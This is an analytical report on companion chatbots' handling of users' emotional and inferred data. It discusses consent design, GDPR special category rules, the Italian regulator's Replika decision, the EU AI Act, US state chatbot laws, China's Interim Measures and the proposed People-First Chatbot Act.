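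Providers can change their terms after a user has become attached to a chatbot. Zhan and colleagues found that several of the six platforms they studied treated continued use as agreement to new terms. One was Grok, whose companion Ani was in the study. Its terms for users worldwide allowed the company to give notice by changing the date at the top of the document. A user could therefore accept new rules about their private conversations by continuing to chat, without knowing that the rules had changed.

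Consent can still be free when refusing it means losing something. If a user doesn't let a companion store details of their divorce, it can't recall them later, but the user loses only what the data would have provided. It is different if a company denies the companion to users who won't let it train future models on their data, because the companion's current replies don't depend on that training. The fairest test is probably whether users can refuse each use of their data and keep everything that doesn't depend on it.

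It is hard for users to give specific consent when a provider asks for a single agreement to everything. All six platforms in Zhan and colleagues' study justified collecting chats as necessary to run or protect the service, and most also authorised broad further uses such as product improvement and analytics. Replika and Maoxiang listed marketing as a purpose, Grok ruled it out, and the others did not mention it. Only three of the six let users refuse the use of their data for training.

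Users distinguish between different uses of their chats. One of Chiu and Foote's participants was comfortable with companies using conversations to improve their products, but worried about misuse and breaches. A Reddit user who had paid for a companion app deleted their account over a policy that allowed training on private role-play. Both had been willing to let a company store their chats, but a single "I agree" button would not record which uses each of them accepted.

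### Design that steers people towards agreement

Providers also influence users' answers by how they present the choice. Researchers call a deceptive or manipulative design a dark pattern, and the best-documented chatbot example is an old one. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) examined how ChatGPT users could opt out of training at the time. To opt out in the settings, users had to give up their chat history. A separate form let them opt out and keep it, but OpenAI linked to the form in a help article. Several participants were reluctant to opt out, and one thought that sharing data was mandatory.

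This design fails the test of free choice described above, because OpenAI could already offer chat history without training on the chats, as the hidden form shows. A user who looked only at the settings page would have thought they had to give up their chat history to opt out of training.

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), published in May 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, classifies the manipulative designs known as dark patterns. Luria told 404 Media (*New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*) that these designs shaped people's interactions with all the major chatbot interfaces. Most were small, but she said they could add up to privacy harm, financial loss and the exploitation of emotional attachment. The classification does not measure how many people would have refused consent without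 these designs. An experiment that showed different users different consent screens would provide better evidence of that.

Reassuring language can have a similar effect without layout tricks. The phrase "You're in control" appears five times in OpenAI's documentation about memory, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Users could delete saved memories or turn the feature off, but ChatGPT saved most memories without being asked, so users mostly exercised control after a memory had been saved.

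The strongest influence on whether companion chatbot users consent may be the conversation itself. A friendly character could ask a lonely user to turn on memory so that it can "know you better", and refusing would then feel like rejecting a friend. An ordinary settings page can't apply that kind of pressure, which is a good reason for the company to request consent in its own plain text rather than in the character's voice.

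### Asking at sign-up or when a memory is saved

Companies could ask for consent later, when the app has a specific note to save. After the message about antidepressants, the app could show the proposed note, "User has stopped taking antidepressants", with buttons to save it or not. The user would know exactly what the company wanted to keep, and would see that the software would turn one late-night remark into a lasting record. Azam and colleagues argue for protections at each stage of use, and they cite earlier research that privacy notices work better when they are timely and give people something they can act on. They did not test such prompts on users of companion chatbots.

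Asking people to approve every memory would interrupt them often. The 65 people with saved memories in Dash and colleagues' audit had about 32 each, so each would have seen about 32 prompts on average, many over trivial matters such as a favourite band. People would soon learn to press "save" without reading. If the app asked only about special category data, which made up 7% of those memories, the average would fall to about two prompts per person. That seems acceptable for decisions about saving information on health or sex life.

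Consent prompts would be more of a burden in a companion chatbot, where someone who talks about depression every night could see one every night. The app could ask once about a whole subject, such as mental health, but that would bring back some of the vagueness of consent at sign-up. It could also hold sensitive notes until the next morning and show them together, so that a distressed person wouldn't have to make a decision about their data at 1 a.m. If the user ignored the request, the app should discard the notes, because saving them would treat silence as consent.

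Prompts also depend on software to recognise sensitive information. GPT-4o's labels in the audit were only a rough guide, so a similar filter would miss some sensitive notes and interrupt people over harmless ones. Dash and colleagues propose a tool that would warn users about sensitive inferences, which are even harder to recognise because the user never stated the information.

Recent changes to ChatGPT also make it harder to decide when to ask for consent, because its background summaries have no obvious moment at which the software saves a particular note. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 users could no longer see individual entries by default. A provider could still ask for approval when a summary first mentioned health or sexuality, but it would have to design the system to detect this. If a user pressed "don't save" on a prompt about memory, the company would still have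 the chat log, though the user might well think it had kept nothing.

It is reasonable to use sign-up to explain basics such as who runs the service and how long it keeps chats. But sensitive memories don't exist yet at that point, so sign-up is a poor time to ask permission to store them. A few later prompts look better, provided the company accepts a refusal and does not keep asking.

### Can an adult knowingly accept the bargain?

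There is a serious case for leaving the decision to users. Adults confide in strangers without a formal consent process. Companion users get something they value in return for their data, and some think carefully about the exchange. One of Chiu and Foote's participants had researched the privacy rules from the first day and was comfortable with them. Four used fake names, one used a separate email address, and several would not share photographs. Stricter consent rules could make companions more tiresome to use, or make them retain less of past conversations, for people who understand and accept the risks, including some who have few other people to talk to.

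These precautions mainly protect users from being identified. A fake name does not stop a provider from inferring that a user is lonely, or from using this to decide what to show them. People can only accept a risk they know about, and the users in Chen and colleagues' study were surprised by what the software had kept.

Resignation is also easy to mistake for acceptance. One of Chiu and Foote's participants did not care much because their data was "probably not as important in the long run". Another felt in control of what they typed but of little else. Such people keep using the app, so the company cannot distinguish them from the participant who did the research. A provider could tell them apart by offering the same companion at the same price with and without training on chats. If most users still chose to share, the argument that adults can decide for themselves would be much stronger.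 Three of the six platforms that Zhan and colleagues studied gave users no such option.

Even a fully informed user can consent only for themselves. One participant had told a companion chatbot about their own mental health and about events in the lives of their family and friends, who had not consented.

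## How general data protection law treats emotional and inferred information

Under the GDPR, a provider may need one legal basis to answer a user's message about antidepressants, another to save a note of it and a third to train a model on it. The GDPR also applies to American companies that offer their chatbots to people in the EU.

### A legal basis for each use

Replying to users is the easiest use of their messages to justify. The provider cannot hold the conversation a user has asked for without reading the messages, so its contract with the user covers this use. Luka gave that basis for Replika's conversations when Italy's data protection authority questioned it in 2023, according to the authority's full decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025).

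Contract is a weaker legal basis for a chatbot's memory. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a company can rely on contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service it has agreed to provide. The court doubted that personalised content on Facebook met this test, since Meta could run the network without it. Guidelines issued in 2019 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, were slightly less strict, accepting that personalisation can be an intrinsic and expected part of some services.

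A companion chatbot whose selling point is remembering its user is arguably one of those services. The argument is much weaker for a general assistant with optional memory, which plainly works with memory off, so its provider would be safer asking for consent.

The same guidelines say that contract is generally the wrong legal basis for improving a model, so providers turn to legitimate interests. They must identify a lawful interest, show that they need the data to pursue it, and weigh it against users' rights and reasonable expectations. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that a company can have a legitimate interest in developing a conversational agent, but left the weighing to be done case by case. Users' expectations are a problem for companion chatbots because most of the British users in Grosse and Ebert's survey did not know that data could be used for training.

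Luka claimed legitimate interests as its legal basis for training too. It told the regulator that it used only reactions such as "like" or "offensive", satisfaction ratings, and snippets of conversation that gave them context. It said this involved no personal data because it removed names and other identifiers and then shuffled the snippets. If the snippets were anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to them. But the details in a snippet may identify someone even without a name, and a company is still processing personal data when it strips names from a chat log.

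### When a feeling becomes special category data

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies to process certain kinds of personal data unless an exception applies. The list covers health, sex life, sexual orientation, beliefs, political opinions, ethnic origin, trade union membership, genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. It does not include emotions, so information about a person's grief or jealousy is ordinary personal data unless it also reveals something on the list.

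The exceptions include explicit consent, but not contract or legitimate interests. A provider can therefore rely on its contract with the user to answer a message about a dull day at work, but will usually also need explicit consent to answer one about depression.

The Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their interests, including their partner's name, for publication online. The Court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, and that such data gets the extra protection. *Lindenapotheke* (2024) concerned a pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court treated the orders as health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else. Its adviser, Advocate General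 Szpunar, had recommended the opposite, reasoning that such orders support only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions.

Three invented messages show roughly where the line falls:

| Message to a companion | What it reveals | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| "I felt lonely all weekend." | An emotion | Ordinary personal data |
| "I stopped my antidepressants after the divorce and can't sleep." | Medication and symptoms | Health data |
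| "My wife forgot our anniversary again", from a user called Anna | The probable sexual orientation of two people | Special category data |

The classification of the message about loneliness is the most likely to change. Twenty similar messages, most of them sent at 3 a.m., could support a conclusion about the user's mental health. After *Lindenapotheke*, that conclusion does not have to be certain for the stricter rules to apply, though the Court has not said how probable it must be. A provider that applies those rules only once the word "depression" appears is probably applying them too late.

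Sorting messages one by one may not help much, because a year of chat with a companion chatbot will almost always contain something sensitive. In the Meta case, the Court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item.

Luka told the regulator that Replika did not collect special category data, because users shared such details spontaneously and thereby gave explicit consent. This argument is weak because explicit consent requires an express statement, and the user who wrote about antidepressants did not make one by telling the chatbot a fact. The exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" doesn't fit either, since the user believed the conversation was private.

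A message about depression reaches the server before anyone can ask permission to process it, so the provider has to ask in advance. It has to do this in a short request that covers reading and answering sensitive messages, and it can leave questions about memory and training for later. If a user refuses, the provider cannot safely discuss their health with them, which is a real loss but a direct result of the refusal.

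Nobody has a good solution for handling data about the people whom users mention. A user can consent to the processing of data about her own sexual orientation, but not about her wife's. Replika's 2022 privacy policy had a section called "People mentioned in the chat", so its developer, Luka, knew that it held such data. A strict reading of Article 9 of the GDPR would stop a companion chatbot from discussing the illness of a user's brother without the brother's explicit consent, but no regulator seems eager to enforce that reading.

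### Whether an inferred trait counts

A chatbot's note that "User is coping badly with the divorce and may be depressed" is personal data under the GDPR, even though it is a guess. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. The same reasoning should apply to a language model's assessment of a user.

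A chatbot's guess that a user is depressed is very likely health data as well. In the Meta case, the Court said that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A provider therefore cannot defend a note recording that guess by showing that the user was never depressed, or that its software wrote the note unprompted.

Other inferred traits are harder to classify. "Anxious attachment style" is a psychological term for how someone behaves in relationships, but it is not a diagnosis. Neither are the lists of emotional triggers that Miru, one of the open-source companions, keeps about its users. The Court's rulings don't settle whether such traits are health data. A regulator could treat them as health data because they bear on mental health, or as ordinary data because many healthy people have them.

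A safety label such as "Self-harm risk: high" is clearly about health. Article 9 has an exception for protecting someone's life, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and most people typing to a chatbot can consent. Unless a national law provides another ground, the provider may therefore have to get explicit consent to crisis detection in advance, from users who do not expect a crisis.

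### The Replika case

Italy's regulator has taken the best-known action against a companion chatbot. After press reports and some checks of its own, it issued an urgent order on 2 February 2023 barring Luka, the company behind Replika, from processing the data of people in Italy. Luka blocked access to Replika there. The order cited possible breaches of several GDPR articles, including Article 9, and pointed to replies unsuitable for children and vulnerable people.

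In June 2023, the regulator agreed to lift the block if Luka met certain conditions. Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy before they registered, add an age check, and stop children from entering a new date of birth after the app turned them away. It also had to make it easy for users to exercise their data rights, and submit plans for keeping out under-18s and letting users report inappropriate replies.

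Formal proceedings followed in February 2024. Luka neither answered the charges nor asked for a hearing. The final decision, of 10 April 2025, judged Replika as it had stood on the day of the block:

| GDPR articles | What the law required | What the regulator found |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(a) and 6 | A legal basis for each use of personal data | The policy mentioned contract, consent and other authorisation only in general terms. It tied none of them to a particular use and gave no basis for developing the model. |
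| 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | Clear and complete information for users | The policy was only in English, did not separate chatting from model development and gave no storage period. It did not say that the service was for adults only, and it was misleading about transfers to the US and automated decisions. |
| 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1) | Data minimisation, with safeguards built into the design | Replika had no age check and did not block users who said they were minors, so Luka processed children's data for a service meant only for adults. |

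The regulator dropped another charge about children's consent. It reasoned that Luka did not offer Replika to minors and so did not need a legal basis for processing their data. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the finding that Luka had processed minors' data.

Some faults remained in 2025. The privacy policy was still only in English and gave no storage period. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep the account, and someone who failed the age check could pass it by opening a private browser window and using another email address. The regulator gave Luka 30 days to fix these faults. Garante privacy's *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025, announced the €5 million fine. Luka could halve the fine by paying within sixty days, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc*.

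The decision has become a standard reference for companion chatbots, but it does not settle whether a provider needs explicit consent to discuss a user's depression. The regulator punished Luka for failing to state its legal bases and expressly left open whether contract and legitimate interests were valid ones. It also did not rule on Luka's theory of spontaneous consent, because the 2024 charges omitted Article 9, which the regulator had cited in 2023.

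The regulator left the question of legal bases to a separate inquiry into the model's whole life cycle. It has asked Luka what kinds of data the company used for training, how it assessed the risks, and whether it anonymised the data or pseudonymised it (replaced names with codes that someone could trace back). The regulator does not appear to have published a result from that inquiry by December 2026.

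Luka has appealed against the decision, and no judgment seems to have followed. It has some reason for optimism, because a court in Rome annulled the same regulator's €15 million fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. The ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point and has implications for how regulators handle cross-border cases, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Luka told the Italian regulator that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge. The regulator rejected this because Luka gave no company name, address or documents, and Luka's own terms described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. If Luka produces better evidence on appeal, it could win without any court considering how Replika handled its users' data.

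### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as the face, the voice or the way someone moves. A companion chatbot that infers emotions only from the words users type falls outside this definition, because those words are not biometric data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions confirm this, but they include software that infers emotions from typing rhythm.

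The same sentence can therefore be treated differently depending on whether the software analyzes the user's voice or only the words. Replika has both a written and a voice interface. The rules would apply if a companion's software detected sadness in a user's tone of voice, but probably not if it turned the speech into text and found the sadness in the words. This is odd, because six months of written confessions reveal far more about someone's state of mind than a tremor in the voice.

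Even a voice companion faces limited duties under the EU AI Act. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but not in private use of a chatbot. Where emotion recognition is allowed, whoever deploys it must tell people that it is operating. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. A 2026 agreement postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm NautaDutilh's review, *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act's transparency duties, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, have applied since 2 August 2026.

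The Act also prohibits AI systems, including text companions, that cause significant harm through manipulative techniques or by exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A provider that used a person's inferred despair to sell them something could fall under this ban, but a regulator would have to prove the harm. The Act does not list loneliness as a vulnerability, although it is arguably part of a person's social situation.

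### How far the digital omnibus has gone

The GDPR may soon become more permissive. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the two changes that matter most here. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests. A new exception in Article 9 would allow them to process special category data that ends up in AI training sets.

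In April 2026, the member states explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October, however, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a position that allows AI training on personal data under legitimate interests, with a right to object. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

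White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. The plan could have taken many pseudonymised chat logs out of the GDPR's scope. But the Council's text would allow the use of sensitive data in AI training, subject to safeguards.

noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls the result "digital expropriation" and argues that any processing "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful. In Rudl's more restrained account, the existing article on legal bases stays in place. The right to object also remains, though noyb points out that it would have applied anyway. Companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, so the immediate change might be small. The larger effect would be to make it harder for regulators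 to tell a provider that its users' rights outweigh its interest in their chats.

The exception for sensitive data probably would not suit companion chatbots. It makes most sense for a company that collects a large part of the internet and finds some medical details in it. A companion chatbot's logs are full of such details because the product encourages users to share them, so a regulator could reasonably refuse to treat their collection as incidental.

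None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has not agreed its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses how these would affect users. Parliament's talks paused in early December because of a split within its largest political group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv. Once Parliament has a position, it must negotiate a common text with the Council. Until they agree on one, the GDPR applies to companion chatbots unchanged.

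### The United States

In the United States, a user's protection depends heavily on who runs the chatbot and where the user lives. HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, binds health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, though many people assume it covers anything they say about their health. The Congressional Research Service explains that HIPAA may apply to a chatbot if one of these organisations uses it to process patients' information. A hospital would have to protect a message about antidepressants sent to its chatbot as a medical record, but HIPAA might not apply if the user sent the same message to Replika, which is neither a clinic nor an insurer.

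The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. To prove deception, it must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of promising to keep health information private and then sharing it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million.

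A false promise of secrecy from a companion chatbot looks like a similar case, except that a fictional character made the promise, so the FTC would have to treat the character's words as the company's. Its argument would be stronger if the company knew that its characters made such promises and did nothing. The FTC's power over deception does not cover a provider that openly reserves the right to use chats however it likes, because that provider has deceived nobody. The FTC can also challenge unfair practices, but it must then show substantial injury. In September 2025, it opened an inquiry into seven companies whose chatbots act as companions. It asked about effects on minors, including how the companies comply with existing privacy requirements.

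State laws come closer to the European approach, though they differ in what they treat as sensitive. Virginia requires consent for processing data that reveals a mental or physical health diagnosis. That would cover a user's statement "I have been diagnosed with depression" but probably not "I can't stop crying."

Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 goes much further. It covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, and it expressly includes health information that an algorithm infers from other data. An inference that a user "may be depressed" is therefore plainly protected, even if the user never mentioned health. A company needs consent to collect such data beyond what the requested service requires, and separate consent to share it. Users can also sue companies that violate the law. As in European law, the weak point is that a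 company offering a companion chatbot can claim that its service requires almost all the data it collects.

California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics or psychological trends. The state's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that consumers who ask for their data are entitled to see inferences the company generated itself. The law also limits how much information a business may collect, keep and share. Users in states with no such law have little protection beyond the FTC and the provider's own promises, though a few states have started to write rules specifically for chatbots.

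### Should the law regulate inference itself?

Some scholars think even the stronger of these laws focus too much on data collection. Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, argues that data protection developed around collection, while AI systems increasingly get their value from inference. A chatbot may infer from a user's tone and recurring themes that she is lonely, even if she never says so. He proposes "inference protection", which would focus on whether a company drew sensitive inferences, whether it needed them, and whether it used them to shape the user's behaviour.

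In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt accept that inferences can be personal data, but argue that European law does little to check whether they are reasonable. They propose additional duties for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation and that are hard to verify but used in important decisions. A company would have to explain beforehand why the data was an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference was relevant to its purpose, and whether the method was accurate and reliable. People could later challenge an inference as unreasonable.

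One objection is that a chatbot cannot hold a conversation without making inferences, so a rule that covered every inference would prohibit much of what makes these systems helpful. If a user writes "fine, whatever", for example, a useful reply depends on recognising that the user is not fine. A companion chatbot that had to justify each such guess would be very poor at conversation, and one that avoided inferring despair could miss a suicidal user.

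This objection is strong against a rule that restricts inference itself, but it does not apply to a rule that restricts storing inferences. A chatbot can infer that a user is upset, reply kindly and store nothing. Saving "may be depressed" to a lasting profile is a separate step that developers can leave out, as the developers of the open-source assistant GAIA did. A law could allow temporary inferences but require explicit consent to store them, with an exception for safety labels that the provider uses only for safety.

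A storage rule would not be enough on its own, because a provider that keeps the chat log can draw the same inference again later, and it can exploit an inference without saving it. For example, software that detects loneliness could immediately offer the user a discounted subscription. Both Chesterman's question about behaviour and a flat ban on using sensitive inferences for sales or advertising would cover this. A ban is also easier to state than a test of whether an inference was necessary, which providers will always claim to meet.

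Wachter and Mittelstadt's demand for reliability suits companion chatbots less well than credit scoring. A lender can check its predictions against who repaid, but to check its guesses about depression, a companion's provider would have to collect clinical information showing which users were really depressed. It would be better to show users such guesses and delete any they don't want to keep.

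## Laws written for companion chatbots: data protections and monitoring duties

Some governments have also passed laws for companion chatbots. China's law has detailed rules on stored conversations. Most of the American laws focus on suicide, children and deception, and leave adults' data to general privacy law in states that have one. Almost all of them also require providers to monitor users for signs of danger, so a law meant to protect users can increase what a company records about them.

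### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and four other agencies issued China's Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the Measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction. The Measures might or might not cover a general assistant that someone confides in every night. The firm thinks they probably do not reach providers based abroad.

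The main data rules are in Article 16, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translates in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers must protect interaction data with measures such as encryption and access controls. They may not pass it to third parties unless a law provides for this or the rights holder clearly agrees. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat logs. Providers must get a user's separate consent before training a model on interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information, unless another law provides otherwise.

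The rule on training was broader in the December 2025 draft. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates the draft as requiring separate consent for training on "user interaction data or users' sensitive personal information". That wording covered a chat about football as well as one about depression, while the final rule covers only the one about depression.

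Geopolitechs had warned that the draft would hurt developers. Nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China trained on users' data by default and let them opt out, and under the draft such data would have become "almost impossible to obtain". The narrower wording looks like a concession to this concern, though the regulator may have had other reasons. Geopolitechs was assuming that most users would refuse if asked clearly. If that is right, the opt-out system was collecting data from many people who did not want to give it.

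Providers can apparently keep the opt-out default for ordinary chats, but they then have to separate out the sensitive ones. Software does this poorly, as GPT-4o's labelling of ChatGPT's saved memories showed. China's general privacy law also defines sensitive information loosely, as anything whose leak could easily harm a person's dignity or safety, such as health or religious information. A message about loneliness might qualify. Providers would be safest asking for consent before training on any chats, as the draft would have required. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun advise that the industry's opt-out practice may have to change.

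More unusually, Article 8 forbids providers to generate content that draws out users' private or personal information. Read literally, this would stop a companion chatbot from asking why a user can't sleep, but the rule is presumably narrower, since the Measures expressly cover emotional care and support. It addresses the chatbot's own part in getting people to disclose more, which most privacy laws don't cover.

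The draft contained no fines of its own (贾 and 龙, 2025, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*). The final version allows fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The fines rise to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. These sums are small for a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop offering the service.

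The small fines apply only where no other law sets a penalty. China's Personal Information Protection Law already requires separate consent for processing sensitive information, and it allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations. A provider that secretly trained on users' accounts of their depression could therefore be fined far more than 200,000 yuan.

### The American state laws

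According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve US states had passed companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ten add special duties for minors, and several prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. Data protection requirements are not common to all twelve and appear mainly in the rules for minors, which generally require tools that let parents manage privacy settings and screen time.

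Colorado's bill was more precise than most about what such settings should control. The introduced version (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) let minors decide whether the service kept information from their chats to personalise later ones, and whether it used their data for training. A teenager could therefore let a companion remember past chats but refuse to have their data used for training. The official summary of the enacted law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, describes the tools more generally, as ways for minors or their parents to manage privacy and account settings, and lists them only for minors. Violations cost $20,000 each with no overall cap, according to Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group.

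New York's statute, as published by the New York State Senate, makes stored information central to its definition of an AI companion. Under the statute, an AI companion simulates a sustained human relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking emotional questions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) does not limit how long providers keep what users say, or what else they do with it. Its sections cover definitions, prohibitions, notifications, enforcement and severability. The prohibitions section requires a protocol for suicidal users, and the notifications section requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not communicating with a human.

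A chatbot has to do all three things to count as a companion under this definition, which gives providers an incentive to drop one of them. A chatbot that remembers nothing needs no suicide protocol under this law, however intimate its conversations. A provider could also avoid the law entirely by removing the unprompted questions, even if it kept its store of memories.

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, defines companion chatbots more broadly. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), which compares the law with the Chinese draft, describes it as covering systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. SB 243 does not restrict providers' use of chat logs either. From July 2027, providers must report annually on their suicide protocols and how often they refer users to crisis services. The reports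 may not include users' personal information, which shows that a state can supervise crisis detection without collecting anyone's conversations.

Many people confide in general assistants, so which chatbots a law covers matters as much as what it requires. Tobey and colleagues report that the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". That definition should include ChatGPT. Companies are contesting these definitions. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, an NPR investigation (McQue, 2026), describes attempts by tech companies to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

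A 2025 Utah law protects data more strictly, but Tobey and colleagues leave it out of the twelve because it covers mental health chatbots. Providers may not sell or share users' messages or identifiable health information, with a few exceptions, and may not use the messages to target advertisements. In Utah, the provider of a chatbot sold as a therapist therefore has much stricter duties over a message about antidepressants than the provider of one sold as a girlfriend.

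More states may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. One of these, which has passed one chamber of Michigan's legislature, would restrict AI training and the collection or sharing of data. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that New Jersey's A5607 would limit the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and generally require their deletion after two years. The bill was still in committee in mid-November.

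### The People-First Chatbot Act

New Jersey's bill follows a model written by the advocacy groups Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal bill based on the same model, the *People-First Chatbot Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), in the House on 9 July. It covers all chatbots, including general assistants, except those confined to a narrow purpose.

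Its definition of consent requires a provider to ask about a specific use in a separate, plainly written notice, and to make refusing at least as prominent and as quick as agreeing. Accepting general terms of use would not count as consent, nor would continuing to use the chatbot, which several companion platforms now treat as agreement to new terms. Consent would also be invalid if the provider obtained it through a false statement or a dark pattern.

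Providers would need this consent to train on adults' chats or personal data, and could not train on minors' chats or personal data at all. They could not deny service to adults who refused, charge them more, or give them a worse product. This is close to the test of free choice proposed earlier.

The bill would ban selling chat logs or using them to decide whether to show someone an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. Providers would have to delete logs after five years unless the law required longer retention. Users could download their logs and have them and other personal data deleted on request. Five years is a long time to keep a record of someone's lowest moments, and New Jersey's two-year limit shows that advocates of the same model can accept a shorter period.

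Several of these protections cover only the "chat log", which the bill defines as what the user and the chatbot wrote, or a record of it. Inferred traits fall under a separate term, "personal data", so the five-year limit would not apply to a note that a user "may be depressed", and the ban on sales might not either. Another clause partly fills this gap by forbidding providers to use labels for a user's personality or behaviour beyond what the user's request requires. But a user who never learned of the label would have no reason to ask for its deletion, so the provider could keep it after the conversation is deleted.

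The bill treats memory in a similar way. A provider would need consent and an express request that made the data necessary before shaping a chatbot's replies with personal data other than what the user typed or uploaded. When suggesting a holiday, a companion could apparently use the user's old message about antidepressants, but not its own guess that the user is depressed, because the suggestion doesn't require it. This would give some legal force to the distinction between what users said and what software inferred, which the open-source assistant GAIA builds into its memory.

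Another clause would forbid providers from representing chats as confidential. It is clearly aimed at promises like those made by Character.AI's therapist characters, but it does not expressly cover a chatbot's output, as the neighbouring ban on posing as a licensed professional does. A company could therefore argue that a fictional character's promise was not the company's own.

The rule on government access has a similar gap. In Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans' Privacy* (2026), the sponsors describe it as preventing companies from giving police access to chat logs without a warrant. The clause only stops government bodies from compelling access without one, so a company that volunteered the logs would not violate it. Where the rule applies, it is strict, because it refers to the section of federal law on wiretaps,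 which demands more than an ordinary search warrant.

The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and users could enforce the act, and users could claim up to $10,000 per violation of its data rules. But the House has only referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the bill-tracking page *To require artificial intelligence chatbot providers to provide data privacy and security* (wtfvote.us, 2026). The bill will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a narrower federal proposal that would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems.

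The table compares the Chinese rules, two state laws already in force and the House bill. "No rule" means the chatbot law itself has no rule on that point, though a general privacy law may still apply.

| Duty | China's Interim Measures | New York and California | People-First Chatbot Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Separate consent for sensitive information | No rule | Adults' consent; banned for minors |
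| Sale or sharing | Consent or legal authority | No rule | Sale of chat logs banned |
| Targeting advertisements | No specific rule | No rule | Use of chat logs banned |
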